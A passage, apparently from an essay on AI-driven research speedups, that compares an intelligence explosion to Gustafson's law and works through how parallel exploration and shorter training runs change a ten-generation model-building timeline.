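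But Gustafson's scientists had more processors for their larger jobs, while an intelligence explosion driven by software alone has to use the same chips. A company that explored 100 directions at once could give each only 1% of its computing power. That may be enough for ideas that researchers can test on small models or work out on paper, but not for those that need a model close in size to the largest.

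A wide search can also shorten the sequential steps themselves. Suppose a company needs to build ten generations of models in sequence, and each takes six days of research and a 30-day training run. The project takes 360 days. If AI reduced the research time to almost nothing, the project would still take about 300 days, a speedup of only 1.2. But if AI researchers exploring many directions also found a way to train equally good models in three days, the project would take about 30 days, a speedup of 12.
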